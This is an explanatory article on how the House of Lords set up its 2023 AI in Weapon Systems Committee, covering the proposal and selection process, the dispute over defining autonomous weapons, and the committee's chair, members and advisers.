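# The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee: how it was set up in 2023, who sat on it and what it was asked to do

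## Special inquiry committees and the Lords' work on technology

The Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee was a temporary committee of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*, the House set it up on 31 January 2023, with Lord Lisvane as chair and an order to report by 30 November that year. Much of its work concerned autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can select, detect and engage targets with little or no human intervention. These weapons raise legal as well as technical problems. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, including whom and what they may attack, requires judgements that commanders and soldiers have traditionally made themselves, such as whether a person is a combatant or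 whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. The committee titled its report *Proceed with Caution*.

### What a Lords committee can do

The Lords examines bills, proposes changes to them and questions ministers. The elected House of Commons can pass most bills without its consent after a delay. In 2023 most members of the Lords had been appointed for life, many after careers in politics, law, medicine, the armed forces or universities. Because members are not elected, the case for listening to them depends on their knowledge and the time they can give.

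A select committee is a small group of members whom one House appoints to inquire into a subject and report on it. It publishes a list of questions, invites written submissions, examines witnesses in public and agrees a report with recommendations. The government must then reply in writing, normally within two months, as the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) notes. Ministers need not accept any of the recommendations, so a committee has to persuade them through the quality of its evidence, the press and a debate in the chamber. It also competes for attention with many other inquiries. In 2023–24, Lords committees heard 1,065 witnesses and published 57 reports, according to UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2023/24?*

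The weapons committee was a special inquiry committee, with one subject and about ten months to work, and it ended when it had reported. *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Randalls Monitoring, gives the usual size as twelve members. Some special inquiries carry out post-legislative scrutiny, examining how well an existing Act of Parliament has worked. The International Relations and Defence Committee, by contrast, is a sessional committee, a standing body with a broad and continuing remit, and it can return to a subject as often as it likes. The Liaison Committee allocates resources among all the select committees and recommends each year which special inquiries the House should hold.

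### From sport and leisure to four inquiries a year

For much of the twentieth century the Lords had hardly any investigative committees. *Institutions Ignored* (Connolly, Flinders and colleagues, 2022) counts 23 on public issues between the turn of the century and the Second World War, and none between 1940 and 1970. The reasons were partly constitutional, since peers felt that a revising chamber without a mandate should be cautious about challenging the executive. The rest was custom. All peers had equal rights, business was expected to take place on the floor of the House, and members left out of a "select" group resented it.

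The Life Peerages Act 1958 brought in members who expected to work. In December 1971 the leader of the House, Earl Jellicoe, persuaded the Lords to appoint a committee on sport and leisure, its first on a matter of public policy since 1939. Jellicoe hoped for many more. But from 1979 the Commons built up its own system of committees, each following one government department, and the Lords avoided overlapping with them. In 1992 a review led by Jellicoe made it a principle that Lords committees should complement the work of the Commons and not duplicate it.

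That principle favoured committee work on technology over defence. When the Commons dropped its science and technology committee in the reforms of 1979, the Lords filled the gap with one of its own in January 1980. Some peers also wanted a sessional committee on international affairs and security, but by 2010 the Liaison Committee had turned them down four times, on the ground that the Commons already covered the field. The Lords did not set up an International Relations Committee until 2016, and added defence to its title later. So when AI in weapons came up as a subject in 2022, the Lords had four decades of experience with committee work on science, but had had a standing committee on defence for only a few years.

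Temporary committees, then called "ad hoc" committees, multiplied after 2010. That year the Liaison Committee still wanted no more than one at a time. But more than a hundred new life peers had just joined the House, and in 2011 a group under Lord Goodlad argued that some overlap with the Commons was unavoidable and did little harm, provided that the two Houses did different things with the same subject. The Liaison Committee declined the group's proposal for two new sessional committees. Instead it recommended three ad hoc committees at once, and a year later it recommended four. Connolly and colleagues read this as a way to relieve pressure, because temporary committees gave active peers something to do without committing the House to permanent costs. Since 2012 the usual number has been four a session, and at least one has normally done post-legislative scrutiny. The pandemic interrupted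 this pattern in April 2020, when the Liaison Committee recommended a pause so that committees could turn to Covid-19, as the Senior Deputy Speaker reminded the House in a debate (Hansard, 2021).

The name "special inquiry committee" is recent. UK Parliament's notice *Four special inquiry committees recommended by the Lords Liaison Committee* (March 2019) still explained that "special inquiry" meant "formerly ad hoc".

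By then the Liaison Committee was reviewing the whole committee structure. It had begun in January 2018, and the Hansard Society (2018), a body that studies Parliament, described the review as the first full-scale one in 25 years. Committees had been added piecemeal over five decades, and the special inquiries had filled some of the gaps between them, "but not in a systematic fashion". Brexit made the problem urgent, because the European Union Committee and its sub-committees, which had covered everything from data protection to fisheries, were due to disappear at the end of March 2021. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of investigative and scrutiny committees* (2020) completed the plan to address these problems with a set of sessional committees on broad themes. The Lords set up a committee on public services in 2020 and four more in 2021, covering the built environment, the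 environment and climate change, industry and regulators, and justice and home affairs.

The House kept special inquiries alongside the new committees, and there is a fair case for doing so. A sessional committee has to choose among dozens of subjects with a membership that is already set, whereas the House can choose a special inquiry committee's members to suit its one subject. AI in weapons touches defence, foreign policy, computer science and law, and no single sessional committee covers all four.

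A special inquiry committee dissolves when it reports, usually before the government replies. It therefore can't challenge an evasive reply or recall the minister a year later. The Liaison Committee has twice tried to fix this. In 2014 it invited temporary committees to name issues that it should take up about a year after they had reported. In July 2019 it began allowing a former chair to make the case for a follow-up, for which it could co-opt some of the old members and hold a small number of evidence sessions. It published three follow-up reports in the 2019–21 session, on AI, political polling and financial exclusion. These follow-ups help, but they are a weak substitute for a standing committee because they depend on a former chair who is still interested and a Liaison Committee with time to spare.

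### Technology inquiries before and after 2023

Special inquiry committees have done much of the Lords' work on technology. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sat in 2017–18 under Lord Clement-Jones, who later joined the weapons committee. According to Army Technology, it took evidence for ten months from more than 200 witnesses on uses of AI from healthcare to transport. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, appeared on 16 April 2018. For 2019–20 the Liaison Committee recommended an inquiry into democracy and digital technologies. One of the four special inquiries in 2022 combined post-legislative scrutiny of the Fraud Act 2006 with an inquiry into digital fraud. The weapons committee followed in 2023. The House later appointed a committee for 2025 on the UK's engagement with space, which was to consider national space policies and opportunities in space, according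 to UK Parliament's *Lords Liaison Committee recommend four new Committees for 2025* (2024).

These committees had different members and subjects, and none had earlier work of its own to build on. The sessional Communications and Digital Committee, by contrast, published a report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in February 2024, and followed it with reports on growing technology companies and the creative industries. It then opened an inquiry into AI and copyright, which UK Parliament's page for the committee describes as building on those reports, and in January 2026 it questioned two cabinet ministers, Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy, on the subject. It can spread its work over several inquiries because it continues from year to year, while a special inquiry committee has to put everything it wants to say into one report.

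Two other types of committee have dealt with AI. The Liaison Committee held a single evidence session to follow up the 2018 report, and published the result in 2020 as *No Room for Complacency*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, took up the regulation of AI and heard from the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, in February 2026 (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

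The Lords nearly held a second general inquiry into AI. For 2026 the Liaison Committee received 41 suggestions and shortlisted seven, including Lord Rook's "Artificial intelligence and Society". On 12 November 2025 it heard all seven proposers and chose childhood vaccination rates, national resilience, numeracy and the Domestic Abuse Act 2021. The minutes, in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2025), give no reason for passing over AI. The next month the Senior Deputy Speaker told the House that the Liaison Committee considers what other committees are already doing (Hansard, 2025). Other committees were clearly doing a lot of work on AI, including the joint committee on which Lord Rook sat, which was examining AI and human rights. The Liaison Committee tends to publish its choices in the last weeks of the year. At the end of August 2026 its page, UK Parliament's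 *Liaison Committee (Lords)*, listed no recommendation for 2027 among its latest publications.

### The 2018 committee and the definition of an autonomous weapon

Weapons were one of many topics for the 2018 AI committee, but they attracted particular interest from the press. In a later Lords speech, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, Lord Holmes recalled that of all the lines the committee offered to journalists, the one they wanted was something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity".

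The committee had raised a dispute over the definition of "autonomous". The Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Article 36, a campaign group that works on weapons, objected in its commentary *Lords AI committee* that this put autonomous weapons in the realm of science fiction. The group was campaigning on the issue, but it was right on this point, because no weapon of the time understood intent. Other states used a much lower threshold. The United States defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

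A drone that searches an area, recognises a radar and attacks it without anyone approving the strike is an autonomous weapon on the American test, but was only automated on the British one. A minister could therefore have bought such drones and still truthfully said that the UK had no autonomous weapons and no plans to acquire any.

The committee called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments. PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’* reported that these included most other NATO members, among them the United States. The committee thought the definition limited the UK's part in international debate and made a common definition harder to reach. It warned that without agreed wording, the country could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". It recommended that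 the government convene a panel of military and AI experts and, within eight months, bring the UK's definition into line with the one "used by the rest of the world".

The government replied on 28 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and kept the definition. The ministry explained why in a later written answer, UK Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, saying that the group of government experts discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had not yet agreed on an internationally accepted definition.

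The government's reply was a reasonable answer to the recommendation as worded, since the committee had asked the UK to adopt the rest of the world's definition and other countries had not agreed on one. But it did not address the committee's complaint that the British threshold was far higher than everyone else's. The UK could have lowered it without waiting for anyone. The Lords debated the report in November 2018, seven months after the AI committee had ceased to exist (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary who later sat on the weapons committee, pointed out that the experts were about to enter their fourth year of discussion, and called the government's decision to keep waiting for them "beyond disappointment".

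The 2020 follow-up gave the Lords another chance to press the point, and this time the government moved a little. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the government said that the UK had accepted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "autonomy". It is hard to tell whether the Lords' pressure contributed, since a NATO member has its own reasons to use the alliance's terms. The definitions covered autonomous systems in general rather than weapons specifically, so the UK still had no working definition of an autonomous weapon when the Liaison Committee invited proposals for new inquiries in 2022. The weapons committee later asked for one again.

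## How the subject was proposed and selected in 2022

The Lords discussed autonomous weapons again on 25 May 2022, while debating the Liaison Committee's follow-up to the 2018 AI report. Lord Browne of Ladyton raised British policy on them in his speech, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022). A few weeks later the Ministry of Defence published its plans for military AI, and on 6 July the Liaison Committee invited members to propose new special inquiries.

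### British policy on military AI

The Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. The ministry intended to use AI from "'back office' to battlespace", including in weapons, and had more than 200 AI-related research and development programmes running. Its accompanying policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, set out ethical principles and the plan for an advisory panel on AI ethics. The House of Lords Liaison Committee drew on both documents when it recommended an inquiry.

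In its policy statement, the ministry required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any AI weapon that identifies and attacks targets. The phrase is broad enough to cover an officer who approves each strike and, on a generous reading, one who picks a search area and a type of target, then launches a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own. The ministry did not explain how it would decide what a given context required. Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign criticised it for that, although many observers welcomed its acceptance that machines alone should not make targeting decisions.

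The ministry also repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But it still had no operative definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term diplomats use in UN talks, so nobody outside the ministry could check this assurance against a particular weapon.

The government held that IHL already provided "a robust, principle-based framework" and remained the best way to regulate new weapons. The UN talks had stalled. The group of government experts, which began work in 2017, had adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but could not agree on a definition or on rules. In October 2022 the UK and 69 other states called at the UN General Assembly for internationally agreed rules on autonomous weapons, including prohibitions. This call is consistent with the government's view of IHL only if the new rules would spell out what existing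 law already requires.

### Twenty proposals for four places

On 6 July, Lord Gardiner of Kimble, the Senior Deputy Speaker and chair of the Liaison Committee, invited proposals for up to four committees, to be submitted by 9 September. Each proposer had to describe the subject in 100 to 500 words and answer set questions about its purpose, the expertise it would use, the departments it concerned and whether a committee could finish in time. Lord Gardiner expected one of the four committees to carry out post-legislative scrutiny, as usual.

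Members sent in 20 proposals in 2022. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2022* (2021) lists 17 from the year before, none of them on AI in weapons. Two years later there were 45, according to the committee's *Decision document* (2024), so competition was fairly light in 2022.

The competing proposals included inquiries into the government's response to genocide, money laundering regulations, the Ministerial Code, violence against men and boys, and the case for a written constitution. Lord Browne was interested in autonomous weapons but proposed an inquiry into food insecurity. Lord Lisvane, who later chaired the weapons committee, was one of eleven members behind a proposal on how Parliament scrutinises secondary legislation, the detailed law that ministers make under powers in Acts.

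Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed the subject of AI in weapon systems on his own. He had already proposed two technology subjects without success. The House of Lords' *Special Inquiry Committee Proposals for 2021* includes both proposals, one on live facial recognition from March 2020 and one on big data from October 2020.

The Liaison Committee drew up its shortlist on 17 October and published all 20 proposals the next day. On 28 November it heard the lead proposers in person. UK Parliament lists transcripts of five presentations, so the committee chose four of the five finalists. Besides the proposal on weapons, these were Lord Patel's on primary and community care, one on secondary schools from Lord Baker of Dorking and six colleagues, and Baroness Fookes's on horticulture, a subject she too had put forward in 2020. The committee did not choose the inquiry into adolescent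 health proposed by Lord Robertson of Port Ellen, a former secretary general of NATO.

The Liaison Committee agreed its report, HL Paper 104, the same day and published it on 7 December. It gave no reasons for preferring the weapons proposal to the one on adolescent health. But it had told members that it might consider the balance of topics, and adolescent health would have been a second health inquiry alongside primary care. The number of supporters seems to have made little difference, since the proposal with eleven names did not reach the shortlist and three of the four chosen proposals had a single proposer.

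### Lord Clement-Jones's case

The text of the proposal is in Drone Wars UK's *New trials of AI-controlled drones show push towards 'killer robots'* (2023). Lord Clement-Jones argued that Parliament had neglected the subject. No select committee of either House had focused on military AI, and members had had little chance to debate the new defence strategy. Members were clearly interested, since some had recently proposed amendments on autonomous weapons to two defence bills.

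He also presented the inquiry as work left over from the 2018 AI committee, which he had chaired. He wrote that the committee "did not look at military and ethical considerations specifically" and had noted that the area "merits a committee of its own". This slightly understates its work, because it had examined the British definition of an autonomous weapon and asked the government to change it. But it had covered weapons as one topic among many, even though it called military uses the "most emotive and high-stakes area of AI development" (quoted in PoliticsHome's *We are calling for evidence*).

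His most urgent argument was that the UK had to act soon if it wanted to lead the world in ethical AI, as the government said it did. The UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross and most of the countries in the UN talks wanted work to begin on a treaty, and he warned that the "window" for the UK to shape it was "fast closing".

Two days before the deadline, Lord Clement-Jones had co-chaired a meeting on autonomous weapons held by the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members from both Houses. He cited the meeting in his proposal as evidence of interest and expertise. The speakers included a bishop, a defence company's head of research, campaigners and academics. According to the Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022), they agreed that policymakers needed an internationally accepted definition.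 Verity Coyle of Amnesty International complained that the Defence AI Strategy did nothing to support a treaty. Daniel Clarke of Rebellion Defence responded to the general unease about military technology by saying that precision weapons had made warfare less indiscriminate than the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

Lord Clement-Jones feared that the technology would move quickly, but Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, thought that AI would probably need ten years or more to have a substantial effect on warfare, which would have made the matter less urgent. Kaushal's estimate now looks too slow. UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns* (2026) reports that the Conservative peer Baroness Helic told the Lords in June 2026 that AI was already part of surveillance and military decision-making. She was also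 still asking what the government was doing to build international controls. The technology therefore moved about as fast as Lord Clement-Jones had feared, but diplomacy moved more slowly, so a committee reporting in 2023 could still influence it.

An all-party group can hold a meeting like this one, but it cannot require ministers to reply. Lord Clement-Jones made that point when he asked for an inquiry with "transparency, recording and mandated response".

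### The proposal against the four criteria

The Liaison Committee had published four criteria. A proposal should make the best use of members' knowledge and experience, complement the work of the Commons departmental committees, address policy that crosses departmental boundaries, and fit into one year.

On expertise, Lord Clement-Jones pointed to the retired senior officers, faith leaders, ethicists, legal scholars, industry professionals and former ministers who sat in the Lords. This was a strong answer, since the subject needs most of them. But most proposers can meet this criterion easily, because they describe the whole House and not the dozen or so members who will do the work. Lord Clement-Jones had made a similar claim in 2020, when he said the House had "a huge range of experience" on big data.

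His answer on the Commons was weaker. He wrote that the subject did not fall "within the purview" of the Commons committees on defence and foreign affairs, or of the Lords International Relations and Defence Committee. That is hard to accept, because examining a Ministry of Defence strategy is ordinary work for a defence committee, even though none had yet done so. The Liaison Committee was more careful. It noted that the International Relations and Defence Committee was just finishing an inquiry that partly covered emerging technologies, that the Commons Science and Technology Committee had opened one on AI governance and might look at defence, and that the Commons Defence Committee's future programme might overlap to a limited extent. It expected any new committee to consult the others.

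The International Relations and Defence Committee could probably have taken on AI in weapons next, but a full inquiry would have taken up much of its year and left less time for the rest of foreign and defence policy. This is a good reason for a special inquiry, but it is about the committee's time rather than whose remit covered the subject.

Lord Clement-Jones's proposal more easily met the test of crossing departmental boundaries. He listed technology, international law, ethics, foreign policy and defence. He named few departments, but the Liaison Committee's report mentioned the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which was preparing a white paper on AI governance, and the Foreign Office, which was working with that department on an international technology strategy. Most of the policy that mattered for weapons still came from the Ministry of Defence,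 but the treaty talks were as much a matter of foreign policy as of defence.

The requirement to finish within a year was the most doubtful. Lord Clement-Jones listed nine purposes. Two of them, raising awareness and making recommendations, apply to almost any inquiry. The other seven were large subjects:

- how far society should hand military operations over to machines
- the state of the technology and the risks of LAWS
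- whether international law was adequate, and how the treaty talks were going
- the Ministry of Defence's strategy and policy statement
- the effect of remote and autonomous weapons on the balance of power
- civilian technology with military uses, and its export
- whether international limits would hold back British innovation

According to the Liaison Committee's form, most special inquiries hold about 20 one-hour evidence sessions. That is less than three hours for each subject. In 2020 Lord Clement-Jones estimated that an inquiry into facial recognition would need 40 to 60 witnesses, at three to a session. He gave no such estimate this time, but wrote that the objectives were "achievable by November 2023".

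The committee finished in ten months. It began taking evidence in March, heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). That is a respectable amount of evidence, but fewer witnesses than Lord Clement-Jones had once thought necessary for facial recognition alone. An inquiry of this size could deal properly with only some of his seven subjects. The Liaison Committee advised its new committees to "bear in mind what can feasibly be achieved in ten months". It had given much the same advice the year before, so its concern was with special inquiries in general rather than with weapons in particular.

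### The debate of 15 December

The House agreed to all four committees on 15 December 2022, without a vote. The short record on Parallel Parliament (2022), a website that republishes parliamentary debates, shows that only Lord Gardiner mentioned AI or weapons and that members did not discuss whether the subject was a good one. Any real examination of the proposal had taken place in the Liaison Committee.

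Peers complained in the chamber that the Liaison Committee had given all four places to members' own topics and none to post-legislative scrutiny. Lord Hodgson of Astley Abbotts, whose name came first on the unsuccessful proposal about secondary legislation, asked why there were "no lessons to be learned" that year. Lord Cormack wanted such scrutiny to be almost automatic for major and contentious bills, within five years at most. Lord Brownlow of Shurlock Row thought there should be a scrutiny committee every year if possible. He had just served on the committee on the Children and Families Act 2014, which had concluded that eight years was too long to wait. Baroness McIntosh of Pickering raised the backlog of committee reports still waiting for a debate.

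In his opening speech, Lord Gardiner had already defended using all four places for special inquiries. He said that the strength of the proposals justified it, that the Liaison Committee had occasionally left out post-legislative scrutiny before, and that such scrutiny remained "an important field of activity". In reply to the complaints, he added that the previous year's committees had examined two Acts, one on children and families and one on fraud.

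This defence was partly fair. None of the 20 proposals named an Act in its title, so the Liaison Committee would probably have had to choose an Act itself, as it had done with the Children and Families Act. Still, it had told members in July to expect a scrutiny committee and then changed its mind. Without that change, the weapons inquiry might not have happened. There would have been only three places for members' topics, so one of the four chosen topics would have been dropped, and the Liaison Committee did not rank them. The gap in scrutiny committees lasted only a year, as UK Parliament lists an inquiry into the Modern Slavery Act 2015 among the special inquiries of 2024.

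Lord Foulkes of Cumnock worried that inquiries on two of the topics might cover only England. Lord Gardiner promised to remind the committees about the other nations. The issue hardly affected the weapons inquiry, since defence is a matter for the UK government.

### The welcome from campaign groups

The United Nations Association in the UK (UNA-UK) said it was "delighted" by the recommendation and hoped for closer scrutiny of British policy. It coordinated the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wanted a treaty to limit autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK, which had long warned about the development of such weapons, also welcomed the committee in a post about two recent trials. In one, on 14 December, the day before the Lords debate, the American manufacturer General Atomics had let an AI fly one of its large Avenger drones. Drone Wars UK accepted that the trials would not lead directly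 to autonomous weapons, but saw them as building blocks.

UNA-UK's hopes for the inquiry closely followed Lord Clement-Jones's proposal, including the phrase "outsourcing military operations to algorithms". The proposals had been public since October, so UNA-UK may have borrowed his words. Even so, the similarity points to an imbalance in the proposal. Lord Clement-Jones's description mentioned both the risks and the benefits of military AI, but his list of purposes called for an assessment of the "inherent risks" of LAWS and nothing comparable on their military advantages. The Liaison Committee corrected this by putting benefits beside risks in the first item of its suggested scope for the inquiry.

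## The chair and members

In December 2022 the House agreed to hold an inquiry into AI in weapons but did not decide who should carry it out. The Committee of Selection proposes the members. That committee includes the leaders and chief whips of the main parties and the convenor of the Crossbenchers, who belong to no party group. In practice each party and group offers names for its own share of the places, and the House almost always accepts the resulting list.

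On 31 January 2023 Lord Gardiner moved 26 motions on committees together, and the House of Lords (2023) agreed to them without debate. Most of them applied the rotation rule, which moves members off the sessional committees each January so that others get a turn. The last four set up the year's special inquiries and named their members. The rotation helped the weapons committee, because four of its thirteen members gave up places on other committees that afternoon: Lord Browne of Ladyton on environment and climate change, Lord Grocott on the built environment, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger on the national security strategy, and Lord Clement-Jones on the Services Committee, although he took up a new place on industry and regulators. But the weapons committee also had to compete for members who knew about defence. Lord Robertson of Port Ellen, a former defence secretary and former head of NATO,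 joined the International Relations and Defence Committee that day instead.

### The thirteen original members

| Member | Party or group | Relevant experience |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Lisvane (chair) | Crossbench | Former Clerk of the House of Commons |
| Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent | Labour | Former MP on the Commons Defence Committee; ties to the Royal Navy |
| Lord Browne of Ladyton | Labour | Defence Secretary, 2006–08 |
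| Viscount Camrose | Conservative | Hereditary peer who entered the House in 2022 |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Solicitor; chair of the 2017–18 AI committee |
| Bishop of Coventry | Lords Spiritual (Church of England bishops) | Theology and ethics; a diocese known for work on reconciliation |
| Baroness Doocey | Liberal Democrat | Former London Assembly member; oversight of the Metropolitan Police |
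| Lord Fairfax of Cameron | Conservative | Hereditary peer; law and shipping |
| Lord Grocott | Labour | Former MP; government chief whip in the Lords, 2002–08 |
| Lord Hamilton of Epsom | Conservative | Defence minister in the 1980s and 1990s |
| Baroness Hodgson of Abinger | Conservative | Work on women, peace and security |
| Lord Houghton of Richmond | Crossbench | Chief of the Defence Staff, 2013–16 |
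| Baroness Symons of Vernham Dean | Labour | Minister for defence procurement, 1999–2001 |

The Conservatives and Labour had four places each, the Liberal Democrats and the Crossbenchers had two each, and the bishop had the remaining one. Since the Conservatives were in government, nine of the thirteen members had no party reason to defend ministers. The Crossbenchers made up nearly a quarter of the House but had only two places, although one of those was the chair.

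The education and primary care committees each had twelve members, and the horticulture committee had eleven. None of them included a bishop, which may explain why the weapons committee was slightly larger.

None of the four lead proposers became a chair. Lord Baker, Baroness Fookes and Lord Clement-Jones sat as ordinary members of the committees they had proposed, and Lord Patel did not sit on his. It makes sense to keep proposers out of the chair, because they have usually argued for a conclusion already, as Lord Clement-Jones had when he pressed for Britain to help shape a treaty, and witnesses who disagree may doubt that they will get a fair hearing. But sharing the chairs between the parties could explain the choice just as well. The three main parties and the Crossbenchers took one chair each, so the four lead proposers, two of whom were Conservatives, could not all have been chairs.

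### Lord Lisvane

Lord Lisvane was a former Clerk of the House of Commons (Drone Wars UK, *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems*, 2023). The Clerk is the House's most senior official and its chief adviser on procedure. Then known as Robert Rogers, he joined the Commons staff in 1972 and was Clerk from 2011 to 2014. He had never been an MP or a minister.

He was particularly concerned with how ministers make law. On 12 January 2023, less than three weeks before his appointment, he spoke in the House of Lords' *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023) of "a feeling of helplessness" about how much policy had moved from Acts of Parliament into secondary legislation. He had served on the Delegated Powers Committee and was about to finish a term on the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee. In the same debate, another member credited him with 51 years' experience of Parliament (House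 of Lords, 2023). He had also backed a proposal for an inquiry into secondary legislation, which lost to the proposal for the weapons committee.

Lord Lisvane, the chair, brought no expertise in AI, so the committee had to find that elsewhere. This probably did no harm. Nobody could say that he had picked the subject to reach a particular answer, and he knew how committees work, which mattered for a committee with ten months to agree a report. His long-standing concern with scrutiny fits the report's call for Parliament to be at the centre of decisions about autonomous weapons. When the House of Lords (2024) debated the report on 19 April, he complained that the government had accepted this role for Parliament without showing how it would work.

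Lord Hamilton told the House that Lord Lisvane had spent a lot of time with the Commons Defence Committee, which gave him an advantage over many of the other members.

Members praised Lord Lisvane's chairing in that debate. Lord Browne called it "adroit and inclusive". Lord Mitchell, who joined the committee in April 2023, said that he had sat on many Lords committees, "some good, some not so good", and had never seen such skill. Members routinely compliment the chair in such debates, so this praise deserves some caution. Lord Hamilton's carries more weight, because he called Lord Lisvane "absolutely excellent" and then disagreed with part of the report.

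The transcripts give some independent evidence of how well members questioned witnesses. On 30 March 2023, according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Yasmin Afina of the think tank Chatham House argued that slower development of AI would leave time for proper testing. Lord Lisvane called slow AI "pie in the sky", since the companies investing heavily in the technology had no interest in slowing down. Afina answered that developers also had to think about their reputation and legal liability. He replied that a threat to profits might persuade them, but that he did not see how the two were connected. This was good questioning because it made a witness explain who would have to change their behaviour and why they would do so.

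He was also strict about time. On 29 June he allowed about an hour for three witnesses. One of them, the software engineer Laura Nolan, cut short her remarks on testing because she thought he was getting impatient, and he then asked the witnesses to keep their answers as brief as possible (House of Lords transcript). A chair with a deadline has to limit answers, but the committee heard less technical detail as a result.

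### What the members knew

Five of the original thirteen members had worked in defence or a closely related role. Lord Houghton had been Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces. Lord Browne had run the Ministry of Defence while British troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lord Hamilton had been a junior minister for defence procurement in 1986–87 and armed forces minister from 1988 to 1993, and Baroness Symons later held the same procurement post. Baroness Anderson had sat on the Commons Defence Committee as the MP Ruth Smeeth, and declared her association with the Royal Navy when she spoke on the report.

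Most of this experience was old. Lord Hamilton had left the ministry thirty years earlier and Lord Browne fifteen. Even Lord Houghton had retired in 2016, six years before the Defence AI Strategy. But they knew how the ministry buys weapons and how ministers and commanders decide to use them. Lord Hamilton told the House in April 2024 that procurement had been poor for years, including when he was responsible for some of it. He also said that industry used to look to defence to pay for research that might later have civilian uses, but that American technology companies now spend so much that defence benefits from them.

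Baroness Symons, Lord Hamilton and Baroness Hodgson had also served on Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. *Rotation rule and the length of the current session*, an earlier report by the House of Lords Committee of Selection, proposed that Baroness Hodgson join that committee and Lord Hamilton leave it.

The committee's members knew much more about weapon systems than about artificial intelligence. Lord Clement-Jones knew the most about AI policy, having chaired the 2018 inquiry, but he was a lawyer, and the original thirteen members included no computer scientist or engineer. The other special inquiries did better at matching specialists to subjects. The horticulture committee had Baroness Willis of Summertown, a plant scientist, and the primary care committee had two professors of medicine, Baroness Finlay of Llandaff and Lord Kakkar.

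The bishop's place on the committee made sense because the rules of international humanitarian law on protecting civilians resemble tests that Christian writers on just war developed centuries ago. The Bishop of Newcastle drew on that tradition in the 2024 debate when she warned against shifting the moral burden of a decision on to a system with no moral capacity. Lord Grocott and Baroness Doocey were generalists; he had experience of government and she had experience of police oversight.

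### Changes during the inquiry

The membership changed a good deal in the first three months. Viscount Camrose left on 7 March 2023, the day he joined the government as minister for AI and intellectual property, according to UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*. Ministers do not sit on committees that examine the government. On 27 March the House replaced him with Lord Sarfraz, a Conservative and a venture capital investor, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Debate* (2023).

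Baroness Symons left on 16 March, a week before the first public evidence session. Baroness Anderson was still attending on 20 April, but had taken on work as an opposition frontbencher. When she later responded for the Labour Party in the debate on the committee's report, she apologised to Lord Lisvane for being unable to stay on the committee.

Lord Mitchell and Lord Triesman filled the two Labour vacancies on 27 April. Lord Mitchell had built computer-leasing businesses, and UK Parliament's *Lord Mitchell* shows that he had left the Science and Technology Committee two days earlier. He had also served on the inquiry into democracy and digital technologies. Lord Triesman was a former Foreign Office minister. UK Parliament's *Lord Triesman* and *Baroness Symons of Vernham Dean* show that both had done committee work on EU external affairs and on planning for national risks. He was therefore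 the more natural successor to her, and Lord Mitchell to Baroness Anderson, but the pairing matters little because both men joined on the same day.

These changes left the party balance unchanged but altered the mix of experience. The number of members with a defence background fell from five to three, and the committee gained two people who had made their careers in business and technology. The number of women fell from four to two. Baroness Hodgson, one of the two, later told the House that men were doing most AI development and that more women needed to take part, to guard against gender bias.

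The two new Labour members had missed the first three public sessions, which included evidence from international lawyers, a UN official and the American software company Palantir. Attendance was high from then on. All thirteen members came on 8 June, eleven on 29 June and all thirteen on 7 September, when the committee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement (House of Lords transcript).

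The Bishop of Coventry's membership ended on 6 November, a little over two weeks before the other members finished. He had attended throughout the spring and summer, so he helped with the evidence but missed the final stage of the report.

### Advisers and declared interests

The committee made up for its lack of scientists with two specialist advisers. Such advisers suggest witnesses and questions and comment on drafts, but have no vote. Professor Dame Muffy Calder is a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and Adrian Weller works on machine learning at the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Lord Lisvane called the advisers "invaluable". He also thanked Cathy Adams, who guided the members through international humanitarian law.

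Calder also appeared as a witness, with two other experts, in a session on accountability, capability and transparency (House of Lords transcript). Using the same person as adviser and witness narrows the range of advice a little, but advisers normally work in private, and her evidence put at least some of her views on the public record. Writing for PoliticsHome during the inquiry, Lisvane listed planned visits to research establishments in Cambridge, Glasgow and Edinburgh, which include the advisers' home cities.

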